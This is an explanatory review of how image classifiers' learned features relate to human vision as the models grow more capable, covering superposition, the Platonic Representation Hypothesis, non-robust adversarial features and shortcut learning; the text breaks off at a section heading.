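# How learned visual features change as image classifiers grow more capable

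## What an image classifier learns, and what "more capable" and "human-like" mean

An image classifier is a program that names what a photograph shows, choosing from a fixed list. Since 2012 the best classifiers have been neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using constants, called weights or parameters, that are set by training on many examples. The standard collection of examples is ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes, such as tabby cats and suspension bridges. Accuracy on ImageNet has risen from under 60% to about 90%, while the largest networks have grown a hundredfold. During training, a network learns to detect properties of images that nobody specified, such as edges, fur or wheels. Researchers disagree about what happens to these properties as networks improve: whether different networks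 learn the same ones, whether people can understand them, and whether the networks judge images as people and brains do.

### From pixels to a class name

Take a photograph of a tabby cat, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network receives 150,528 numbers and nothing else. The first layer computes a large set of weighted sums of these numbers and, in most designs, replaces negative sums with zero. Each result is an activation. The second layer does the same to the activations of the first, and so on upwards. In ResNet-50, a much-used network of 2015 with 50 such layers, the last layer but one (the penultimate layer) reduces the cat to 2,048 numbers. The final layer combines those numbers with 1,000 sets of weights, one per class, to produce 1,000 class scores. A formula called softmax then turns the scores z into probabilities:

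p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

If "tabby cat" scores 5 and "tiger cat" scores 3, the network assigns "tabby cat" a probability e² ≈ 7.4 times as high. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Top-1 accuracy, usually just called "accuracy", is the share of validation images for which that answer matches the label.

The final step is only a weighted sum, so the penultimate layer's 2,048 numbers must already separate tabby cats from everything else. This is why much of the research on learned features concentrates on the last few layers.

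Networks differ in how much of the photograph each value in a layer can depend on. A convolutional network (CNN), such as ResNet-50, slides small grids of weights, often 3 pixels by 3, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Each grid produces one map of activations, called a channel. After one such layer, an activation depends on a window 3 pixels wide, after two layers 5, and after three layers 7. The window covers the whole cat only deep in the network, though many CNNs also shrink the maps, which widens the window faster. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the photograph into square patches, 196 of them if each is 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, self-attention updates each token with a weighted average over all the tokens, so even in the first layer the token for the ear can include information from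 the tail. Most ViTs add a class token, which belongs to no patch and collects information from the entire image.

### Units, features and superposition

A unit is one neuron or one channel of a convolutional layer, the smallest part of a network whose activity researchers usually inspect. A feature is a property of images that the network represents. A representation is the list of activation values that a layer produces for an image. To compare networks, researchers use the representations of a whole set of images.

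Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units, so features have to share units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) adopt this explanation in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, their study of six vision transformers.

Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and three features to store. Fur alone produces the activations (1, 0), a wheel alone produces (0, 1), and printed text alone produces (0.6, 0.8). Unit A therefore responds to fur and, more weakly, to text, but each feature still has its own direction across the two units. The signal for text is found by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the text direction and adding the results. An image of text gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, while an image of fur gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, a weaker false signal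 that later layers can learn to ignore. This scheme works as long as the three features seldom occur together. If fur at strength 0.6 appears beside a wheel at strength 0.8, the activations are exactly (0.6, 0.8), and no later layer can tell this from text.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to undo the sharing. It is trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a much larger set of directions, using only a few at a time. In the example, an SAE with three directions and a limit of one would describe (0.6, 0.8) as "text, strength 1". Because that description is right for nearly every image but not for the fur beside the wheel, an SAE's directions are best treated as estimates of a network's features. For their larger models, Colin and colleagues used SAEs with 7,680 directions, ten times the width of the layer, and a limit of 38 active directions per patch.

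### What each kind of training rewards

The training regime, meaning the objective and the data, determines which features are useful to learn. Supervised training adjusts the weights to make each photograph's label more probable. This encourages the classifier to use any property that separates the classes, including an object's usual background, but not properties that vary only within a class.

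Self-supervised training uses images alone. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) gives two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, different crops of one photograph. Each turns its crop into a probability distribution, p_s for the student and p_t for the teacher, and training lowers −Σ p_t log p_s, which pulls the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. A second loss term trains the student to match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student, and a third spreads the features of different images apart. Training roughly favours features that stay the same across crops of one photograph and differ between photographs.

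Image-text contrastive training pairs an image network with a text network. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to place each image closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. Google's SigLIP instead scores every image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch. Both methods reward the image network for learning what captions mention, and Oquab and colleagues argue that captions only approximate what an image contains and may leave out fine detail. Captions can also help a network identify objects from text in the image. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet validation set and marked the objects that a viewer can identify only by reading text. On 284 such images, SigLIP scored 6.9 points above its average for single-label images. EfficientNetV2, a supervised network, scored 6.7 points below its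 own average, and the self-supervised DINOv3 scored 1.2 points above its own. The three networks also differ in size and training data, so captions may not account for the whole gap.

Adversarial training alters the training images but keeps their labels. For each photograph, an algorithm searches for the small change in pixel values, within a fixed limit, that most increases the network's error. The network then learns to label the altered photograph correctly, so properties that a tiny change can flip no longer help it.

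### The models, and where accuracy stands

A few networks recur in this literature. AlexNet began the modern period in 2012 by beating all earlier methods on ImageNet. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, followed in 2014. CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 are foundation models, which here means vision models pretrained on very large datasets for general use. In names such as ViT-B/16, the letter after the hyphen gives the model's size (S, B, L, H or g, from small to giant) and the number gives the width of an image patch in pixels.

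The table's parameter counts and accuracies for the four supervised networks, all trained on ImageNet alone, come from *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026). The accuracies of CLIP and DINOv2 come from Oquab and colleagues, and those of SigLIP and DINOv3 from Volkov and colleagues. The size and training data of DINOv3 come from *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Released | Regime | Parameters | Training images | ImageNet accuracy |
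|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | supervised | 61.1M | 1.28M | 56.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | supervised | 6.6M | 1.28M | 69.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | supervised | 25.6M | 1.28M | 76.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 2020 | supervised | 86.6M | 1.28M | 81.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2021 | image-text | about 300M | 400M pairs | 84.3% (linear probe) |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | 2023 | self-supervised | 1.1B | 142M | 86.5% (linear probe) |
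| SigLIP So400M | 2023 | image-text | about 400M | billions of pairs | 84.9% (zero-shot) |
| DINOv3 ViT-7B | 2025 | self-supervised | 6.7B | 1,689M | 86.5% (nearest neighbours) |

The notes in brackets matter because a foundation model has no final layer for the 1,000 classes, so researchers must supply a substitute. A linear probe freezes the network and trains only a new final layer. Zero-shot classification compares the image with the text of each class name and picks the closest, so it needs no labelled images. The nearest-neighbour method takes the label from the training images whose representations lie closest. Switching methods can change a score more than switching models. CLIP's ViT-L/14 reaches 84.3% with a linear probe, but 68.38% zero-shot in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026).

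Experiments on DINOv3 often use its smaller versions, which Meta produced by distillation (training a small network to reproduce the outputs of the large one). *UltraBench 2* (2026) reports 86 million parameters for the ViT-B/16 and 307 million for the ViT-L/16. According to *CanViT* (2026), Meta published accuracy for the smaller ViTs only on ImageNet-ReaL, an earlier set of corrected labels, so their official scores are not directly comparable with the other models' scores.

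In 2026, accuracy is close to a ceiling. In an August comparison by Volkov and colleagues, the best network was EVA-02, a supervised ViT-L, which scored 91.33% on the original labels. Three years earlier, Oquab and colleagues had cited 91.1% as the record. Between those two papers, Meta built Xray-Visual, a model with 2 billion parameters trained on over 15 billion image-text pairs. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) claim a state-of-the-art 89.3% for it.

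Part of the limit on ImageNet accuracy comes from the benchmark's own labels and images. According to Volkov and colleagues, about 12% of the original labels are wrong and a third of the images show more than one class. With corrected labels, SigLIP's accuracy rises by 3.0 points and EVA-02's by 0.05. On single-label images where the old and new labels disagree, SigLIP gives the corrected answer 43.7% of the time and EVA-02 35.6%. A plausible explanation is that networks fitted to ImageNet's labels have learned some of the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. A lead of one or two points among the top-scoring models is therefore weak evidence of better vision.

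### Accuracy, size and data

"More capable" ought to mean that a model does its task better, and most studies measure this by ImageNet accuracy or by transfer to other tasks. Capability, parameter count and amount of training data are different quantities. The effects of the last two are hard to separate because laboratories tend to increase them together. From DINOv2 to DINOv3, the number of parameters grew sixfold and the number of training images twelvefold, and the training method also changed. Comparing the two models alone therefore cannot show which change caused any difference in their features.

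Older networks show that a larger model is not always more accurate. Trained on the same images, GoogLeNet beats AlexNet by 13 points with about a ninth of the parameters. In the list by Galella and colleagues, the ViT-L/16, with 304 million parameters, scores 79.66%, while the much smaller ViT-B/16 scores 81.07%. Distillation allows a cleaner comparison because the architecture stays the same. Oquab and colleagues got 84.5% from a ViT-L trained from scratch and 86.3% from one distilled from their largest model.

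The number of training images is also a poor guide. Oquab and colleagues trained the same ViT-g on two datasets for the same number of steps. It reached 83.3% accuracy with 142 million randomly drawn web images and 85.8% with 142 million selected ones. Training on ImageNet-22k, a larger relative of ImageNet with only 14 million images, gave 85.9%, though the selected set did better on most other tests. Siméoni and colleagues found a similar gap in short training runs, with 84.8% on raw data and 87.2% on their curated mixture.

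A model's abilities also do not always improve together. As DINOv3 trained, its classification accuracy rose steadily, but after about 200,000 steps its patch features became worse for segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to which object. Siméoni and colleagues had to repair these features with another training objective, Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities among an image's patches close to those in an earlier state of the network.

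### Five meanings of "human-like"

Claims that stronger models become more or less human-like can answer any of five questions.

- Do separately trained networks learn the same features? This property is called universality, and researchers test it with similarity scores between networks. No person takes part in the test. It bears on human-likeness only with a further premise, that features which every network finds reflect the visual world and that people find them too.
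- Can people understand the features? Human interpretability is how well people who have seen examples of a feature can predict or describe what activates it.
- Does the model judge similarity as people do? A person may find a buffalo more like a spider than like grass. The distances between a model's representations of the three either agree or disagree.
- Does the model make people's errors? Two observers can each be right 80% of the time and fail on entirely different photographs. Related tests ask whether a model relies on the same cues as people, such as shape rather than texture, or on the same regions of the image.
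- Does the model match brain recordings? Here researchers show the same images to a network and to a monkey or a person, and test how well the activations predict the recorded responses, often in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the late stage of the primate visual system that supports object recognition.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. It might group animals, vehicles and plants much as people do but confuse different pairs of dog breeds than people do, because similarity judgements over many categories are a poor guide to how it classifies a hard individual photograph. It might also use the right part of the picture but encode it in a form that nobody can interpret. Colin and colleagues found signs of this second mismatch. They asked participants to click where a feature would be active in a new image. Across six models, participants' scores had almost no correlation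 with how much each model used the same image regions as people (0.14), but a correlation of 0.84 with how well it matched people's broad similarity judgements. Six models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, and the study could easily have missed a moderate link between shared regions and understandable features.

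## The view that stronger models converge on features people would recognise

Some researchers expect networks to become more human-like simply by getting better at their tasks. They argue that the visual world has real structure, such as objects, parts and materials, and that networks capture it more accurately as they improve. People perceive the same structure, so they should recognise the features of stronger networks.

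### Olah's curve

Chris Olah sketched a graph for a talk around 2017 that plots how interpretable models are against how strong they are. Evan Hubinger (2019) published it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, warning that the post gave his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. The curve starts high with simple models such as linear regression, whose coefficients people can read directly. It then drops into what others have called the "valley of confused abstractions". Olah's theory was that models there are too limited to represent the concepts their task calls for, so they use rough substitutes. For example, a small network might detect a brown fuzzy patch above a dark dot, which often indicates a dog but doesn't correspond to any concept people use. A stronger network can detect the dog's head itself, so the curve rises again. It falls again near human-level performance, because Olah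 expected the concepts of still stronger models to remain crisp but become "quite alien".

In a comment on the discussion post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah later listed the networks he had in mind. The simplest classify MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. A network with no hidden layer between the pixels and the ten class scores is easy to understand because each digit has just one weight per pixel. Adding a single hidden layer makes it very hard to understand. Large convolutional networks trained on MNIST or on CIFAR, a set of tiny colour photographs, are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet is noticeably more interpretable than these, and InceptionV1 is more interpretable still.

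In the same comment, Olah called the graph a "vague intuition" and asked people not to take it too seriously. His observations were informal, and in most of his comparisons the networks differ in more than strength. For example, the MNIST networks recognise ten digits, while AlexNet sorts photographs into a thousand classes. AlexNet and InceptionV1 are a better comparison because both were trained on ImageNet. InceptionV1 is more accurate but much smaller, so greater size cannot explain its clearer features. But this is only one pair of networks, their architectures differ, and Olah's team had spent far more time on InceptionV1 than on most others, which may have made its units look clearer.

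Olah offered other explanations for the pattern and suspected that several operate together. One is overfitting, in which a network memorises peculiarities of its training images. ImageNet is harder to memorise than MNIST, so networks trained on it may have clearer features because of the data, not because they are stronger. Another is that later networks have less superposition, the packing of several features onto shared units. The two could reinforce each other, since a memorised detail appears in very few images, and rare features are the easiest to pack this way. The pattern might also be specific to vision models, or only to the ones he studied.

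These explanations lead to different expectations for today's networks. If limited capacity causes the confusion, better networks should have clearer features. If superposition causes it, clarity depends on how many features a network stores per unit, and that number could rise as the network learns more. In that case, a sparse autoencoder might recover clear features even from a moderately capable network.

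Language models fit the curve less well. In the exchange that prompted Olah's comment, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda pointed out that one-layer transformers trained on text are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. The post's author wondered whether one-layer transformers belong with linear regression on the left of the graph, with today's large language models still in the valley. Nobody has fixed a scale for "strength", so the curve is compatible with either reading and therefore difficult to refute.

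### Universality and natural abstractions

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made part of the intuition more testable by claiming that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them, such as one that detects cars by combining windows above with wheels below. The essay also claims that features are typically understandable. If both claims hold, different networks share many understandable parts, and researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features". The team had seen only a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, recur in AlexNet, InceptionV1 and two other architectures, and they called this evidence anecdotal. They also noted that correlated units would not prove the claim, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for a dog's whole body respond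 to many of the same photographs but are different features. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026) compared pairs of large vision models and found that a few hundred shared features typically gave 89–98% of the full circuits' accuracy.

The natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason to expect people and networks to share features. John Wentworth, who proposed it, treats an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the machine depends mostly on its angle of rotation. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. On this view, a cat's shape and pose affect many photographs of it, while the position of each hair affects hardly any, so people and networks both have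 reason to represent the shape and ignore the individual hairs. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post on its implications, connects the hypothesis to Olah's curve, since a second peak, if there is one, would mean that models can become stronger by acquiring more human-like concepts. The post also limits the prediction to systems whose prior knowledge resembles ours. In the discussion of his project post, *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth accepts that islanders near the equator may never form a concept of snow. He claims only that the available abstractions are roughly discrete, so that two minds with a concept of snow have the same one. A critic there distinguishes the idea that each thing has one natural abstraction from the weaker idea that it has a few useful ones. The weaker idea would allow a classifier to use texture where people use shape.

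### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents the most developed form of the view. It proposes that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, the networks are the prisoners, and photographs and captions are the shadows.

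The hypothesis is about similarities between images rather than individual units. For each pair of images, the researchers multiply the matching activations in the network's two representations and add up the results. The sum measures how similarly the network represents the two images. A table of these sums for all pairs is called a kernel, and two networks have aligned representations if their kernels are similar. The researchers give three reasons why larger and more general networks should become more aligned.

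The more tasks a network must solve, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Fur texture may be enough to tell a cat from a car, but not to count the cats or judge how far away they are. Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis. They regard ImageNet classification as a single task, whereas contrastive training in effect optimises for many at once. Their argument therefore gives more reason to expect convergence from broad training than from higher ImageNet accuracy. They also concede that a system built for one narrow purpose may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

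Larger networks can also compute more functions. If a best representation exists, two large networks are more likely to reach it, while two small ones may be unable to compute it and may learn different approximations instead. This capacity hypothesis also assumes that the best solutions resemble one another internally, which may be false. Suppose a layer has two activations. One network multiplies the first by 100, another multiplies the second by 100, and each reverses the change in its final layer. The two networks give identical answers, but images that are close together in one network's layer can be far apart in the other's. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) shows that this problem is general in deep linear networks, a simplified kind whose layers only compute weighted sums. Perfect alignment can occur in these networks, but most of the solutions with the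 lowest possible error do not have it.

Something must therefore steer training among equally accurate solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest a preference for simplicity. Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and they hypothesise that this tendency strengthens with size. Some of it comes from deliberate penalties such as weight decay, which discourages large weights and so would penalise both of the networks with the factor of 100, and some seems to come from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, also attribute the alignment in the linear proof to gradient descent, but they consider linear networks too simple to explain practical models. The case for convergence depends largely on this preference for simplicity, because without it a larger network merely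 has more ways to differ from other networks.

### What the networks would converge on

Huh and colleagues derive one candidate for the shared endpoint. They imagine a world of separate events in which each event produces exactly one observation, such as a picture or a phrase, and no two events produce the same one. A contrastive network receives two observations, a and b, and must judge whether they occurred close together in time or came from random moments. The best possible network gives the pair this similarity:

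⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

f(a) and f(b) are the two representations, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching activations and adding the results. P(a, b) is the probability that a pair taken close together consists of a and b, while P(a) and P(b) are their overall frequencies. The logarithm, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance.

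Suppose kettles make up 10% of observations and stoves 20%. Random pairs would contain both 2% of the time. If pairs taken close together contain both 8% of the time, the similarity is log(0.08 / 0.02) = log 4, or about 1.4, plus the constant. A network trained on pictures and a network trained on phrases would both learn this similarity, because one-to-one recording preserves the frequencies. In this idealised world, contrastive networks with enough data and capacity learn the same similarities whatever kind of observation they receive.

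The researchers illustrated the idea with colours. They counted how often pairs of colours appear within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 photographs and converted the counts into distances. They also took distances between 20 colour words from language models. Both sets of distances arranged the colours roughly as they are in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look like equal differences to people. This is the paper's most direct link between the statistics of the world and human perception. The photographs support it more strongly than the words do, because people wrote the language models' training text and their perception of colour may have shaped their choice of words.

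The derivation's assumptions don't hold for ordinary photographs. One cat can appear in thousands of different photographs, and a picture taken from the front may not show its tail. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof holds strictly only when every observation preserves all the information in the event. They suggest that otherwise two representations will agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share. The formula also describes the representation an ideal contrastive network would learn, so it cannot show how close any real network has come to it or whether a supervised classifier is converging on the same representation.

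### The experiment on vision models

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks to test whether more capable ones represent images more similarly. They measured capability with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), which has 19 classification tasks on images ranging from everyday photographs to specialised ones. They trained a linear probe for each network and task, and counted a task as solved if the network reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78.

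The researchers measured agreement between networks using mutual k-nearest neighbours, with k = 10, on 1,000 photographs of scenes from Places-365. If two networks each pick the ten photographs closest to a picture of a kitchen and have three in common, they score 0.3 for that picture. Their alignment is the average score over all 1,000 pictures. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance. When the researchers grouped the networks by how many VTAB tasks they solved, the average alignment within a group was higher in the groups that solved more tasks. They conclude that "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way", adapting the opening of *Anna Karenina*.

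The choice of networks weakens that conclusion. Only 17 of the 78 were vision transformers, which varied in size and training regime, and one was an untrained ResNet-50. The other 60 were 11 ResNet-50s and 49 ResNet-18s, all trained contrastively, with a different dataset for each network within each group. Many of the datasets were synthetic. A network trained on artificial patterns is likely to do badly on VTAB and also to sort photographs of kitchens in an unusual way, so the trend may largely reflect the difference between artificial and natural training images. A study that varied only network size, keeping the images and objective the same, would test the capacity argument more directly.

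The trend also depends on how the researchers measured agreement. They first used CKA, which takes account of the similarities among all pairs of images, and found only "a very weak trend". They preferred to compare nearest neighbours because it may not matter exactly how dissimilar a network finds two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. This is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to which images are close together. Bangachev and colleagues make the same criticism, and they report that the CKA trend disappears in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which corrects similarity scores for chance.

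Agreement between networks trained on different kinds of data would be stronger evidence. As Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains, strong models trained on the same images might agree only because they have all learned the quirks of those images. Huh and colleagues therefore also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the agreement score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. The researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. The score is also somewhat inflated because it is the best match among many pairs of layers.

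Part of the agreement between vision and language models comes from the captions, since longer and more detailed captions raised it. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the four authors, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia images and texts contain very similar information by design, unlike most of what people encounter. CLIP, which learned from captions, matched the language models more closely than the other vision models did, and further training on ImageNet labels reduced the match. Training a network to classify can therefore move its representation away from the one that models supposedly converge on.

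### From agreement among models to agreement with people

The comparison of the 78 models involved no human participants, so concluding from it that stronger networks have features people would recognise requires several further assumptions.

This view must assume that networks with similar kernels also have similar features. Suppose fur produces the activations (1, 0) in one network and a wheel produces (0, 1), so that each has its own unit. Rotating these activations by 45 degrees gives a second network, with about (0.7, 0.7) for fur and (−0.7, 0.7) for the wheel. The similarities between images do not change, so the two networks have identical kernels, but in the second network, one unit responds to both fur and wheels. Agreement between kernels therefore does not show whether a person could understand the units, though it may be more informative about directions across units. Bangachev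 and colleagues found that features extracted with sparse autoencoders typically agree more across models than the original activations do, which suggests that shared features underlie at least some of the similarity.

The features must also represent the same things in the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores cannot establish this, because of what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a feature responds to cats and also to cat-shaped cushions, it could be a cat detector that sometimes errs or a perfect detector of anything cat-shaped. Even if two networks respond identically to every test image, we cannot tell from this which description is right. Pictures that separate the two possibilities would help, but natural photographs seldom separate them.

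This view requires human vision to have reached, or nearly reached, the same endpoint as the models. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states explicitly that more capable models should match brains better *if* brains share the ideal representation. Huh and colleagues, who spend only one short section on brains, expect a resemblance mainly because evolution prepared human vision for tasks such as recognising and separating objects, which engineers also set for networks. But people learn from moving scenes, with bodies and needs of their own, while most image classifiers learn from still photographs. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post that proposes a weaker alternative to natural abstractions, compares the situation to sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar bodies because they faced similar pressures. On that account, convergence can be real but break down when the architecture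 or training changes. Huh and colleagues also note that researchers often set out to imitate human performance. Networks could then become more human-like because their designers kept choosing the human-like ones, even if other forms of intelligence are possible.

Finally, the view holds only if people can recognise the features they share with a network. Much of human vision happens without awareness, so a network could use the same features as the brain and still puzzle people who inspected it. The Circuits team found a mild case in InceptionV1, where some units respond to fine detail on one side of their window and smooth areas on the other. These units surprised and at first confused the researchers, who later concluded that they help find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. Some neuroscientists suggested looking for similar detectors in the brain.

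## The views that capability leads away from human features, or does not decide the matter

Two other views contradict the idea that stronger networks come to use the same features as people. According to the first, networks' features become less human-like as accuracy rises, because training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people can't see. According to the second, the objective and the data determine what a network learns, so two equally accurate networks can differ greatly in how human-like their features are.

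### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an image that a network misclassifies because of a change too small for people to notice. Researchers had tended to regard these failures as aberrations caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the enormous number of possible images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed instead that the changes alter real patterns that people cannot see but that help to classify ordinary photographs.

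They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if, for some positive ρ,

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over all images. A useful feature therefore tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. It is also robust if, for some positive γ, it stays useful after an adversary has made the most damaging change δ within a fixed limit:

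E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds, since it only rewards usefulness.

An example shows why accuracy can favour non-robust features. Suppose a measure of ear shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and a measure of a faint pixel pattern averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both follow independent bell curves, ear shape alone gives the right answer 84% of the time, the pattern alone 98%, and the best combination 99%. That combination weights each measure by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 for ear shape and 40 for the pattern. A typical cat scores 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, and any positive score means "cat". If an adversary lowers the pattern measure by 0.2, from +0.1 to −0.1, the score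 becomes 1 − 4 = −3 and the network answers "dog", although the ears look the same.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain patterns invisible to people by building a training set in which only those patterns matched the labels.

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. For each photograph, such as one of a dog, they picked a target class, such as "cat", and searched for a tiny change that made the network give that answer.
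3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new network on the altered photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

In one version, the researchers picked the target classes at random. In the other, they gave each original class a fixed target, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from what people see in the images of this second version would call the dogs in the test set cats. The researchers used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes.

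| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With fixed targets, all the training labels looked wrong to people, and the new network still recognised many real cats. It must have learned the "cat" pattern from the tiny changes, and real photographs of cats must contain that pattern too.

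A companion experiment removed non-robust features instead. The researchers used an adversarially trained network to build a substitute for each photograph, starting from an unrelated image and adjusting its pixels until the network's penultimate layer responded almost as it did to the original. The substitute kept the features the robust network used, while its other features came from the unrelated image and no longer predicted the label. Ordinary training on these substitutes produced a network that resisted adversarial changes fairly well. When the researchers built the substitutes with an ordinary network, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance. Much of the weakness therefore comes from patterns in the data that ordinary training does nothing to exclude.

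These results also complicate the argument from convergence, because separate networks can converge on the same features without those features being ones that people would recognise. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, and Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to shared non-robust features. They trained five architectures on altered photographs made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these photographs.

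### Are the invisible patterns an artefact?

One objection is that CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so the patterns may be accidents of the sample. The test results partly address this, because an accident of the training photographs would not help with new ones. But the test photographs come from the same collection, so a pattern could still reflect how the images were gathered or processed, and larger, more varied data might make it useless. The experiment did not test this possibility with networks trained on hundreds of millions of images.

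Other objections concern the method. In a published reply, Gabriel Goh noted that the tiny changes may add faint traces of the target class's visible features. According to Ilyas and colleagues, he found that this leakage could explain a small part of the accuracy with random targets. It explains the results with fixed targets poorly, because the visible features there point strongly to the wrong class. Goh also showed that the definition of a non-robust feature is too loose. It would include a mixture of ear shape and a meaningless pixel pattern, even though only the ear shape predicts anything. Ilyas and colleagues accept this point, but argue that networks trained on altered photographs could not have succeeded on the test set if all non-robust features were such mixtures.

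In another reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others. A new network trained on them learns nothing useful, so they do not depend on real patterns in photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one network's weights. It also accepts that networks can learn non-robust features even when the visible features contradict the label.

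A narrower claim survives, which is that photographs contain predictive patterns people cannot see and that ordinary training uses them. The view that capability leads away from human features also requires stronger networks to depend more on these patterns, which Ilyas and colleagues did not test. Their theory suggests that stronger networks need not do so. They describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Adversarial training finds it, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one. In that case the training objective, not the level of accuracy, determines which features the network uses.

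### Shortcuts and "superhuman" features

Networks can also differ from people by using patterns that are easy to see. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned location instead of shape, so it did very well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes' positions changed.

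Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it works on test images resembling the training images but fails when conditions change. Photographs allow many shortcuts. Cows usually stand on grass, for example, so a network can learn to recognise the grass, and may then miss a cow on a beach or report sheep on an empty hillside. When a picture combines a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, standard networks classify it as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, because any feature that separates the classes is enough, and the network doesn't have to combine it with the other properties that make an animal a cat.

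More data may not stop networks from relying on shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets contain systematic biases, some obvious and some almost invisible. A higher score on a benchmark with the same biases could therefore reflect better use of shortcuts. This would fit the finding of *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* that, across 84 networks, more accurate ones agreed less with people about which parts of an image matter. However, this argument is stronger for ImageNet accuracy than for broad capability, because few shortcuts work for many tasks at once. It also concerns how networks judge images more than whether people can understand their features. For example, a feature that detects grass is easy to understand even though it is an unreliable way to recognize cows.

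Colin and colleagues found the features of four foundation models harder to interpret than those of a supervised network of similar size. They propose that foundation models perform well partly because of "superhuman" features, which are useful for the task but make little sense to people. This resembles the final fall in Olah's curve, where the concepts of very strong models become alien.

They present the idea as only one reading of their results, and other parts of the study give it little support. Interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance on any of three tasks, and DINOv3 was among the most capable of the six models and among the more interpretable foundation models. A feature can also puzzle people for ordinary reasons, such as responding to large, vague regions of an image. To show that a feature is superhuman, researchers would need evidence that it helps the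 model where people fail.

### What each objective lets a network ignore

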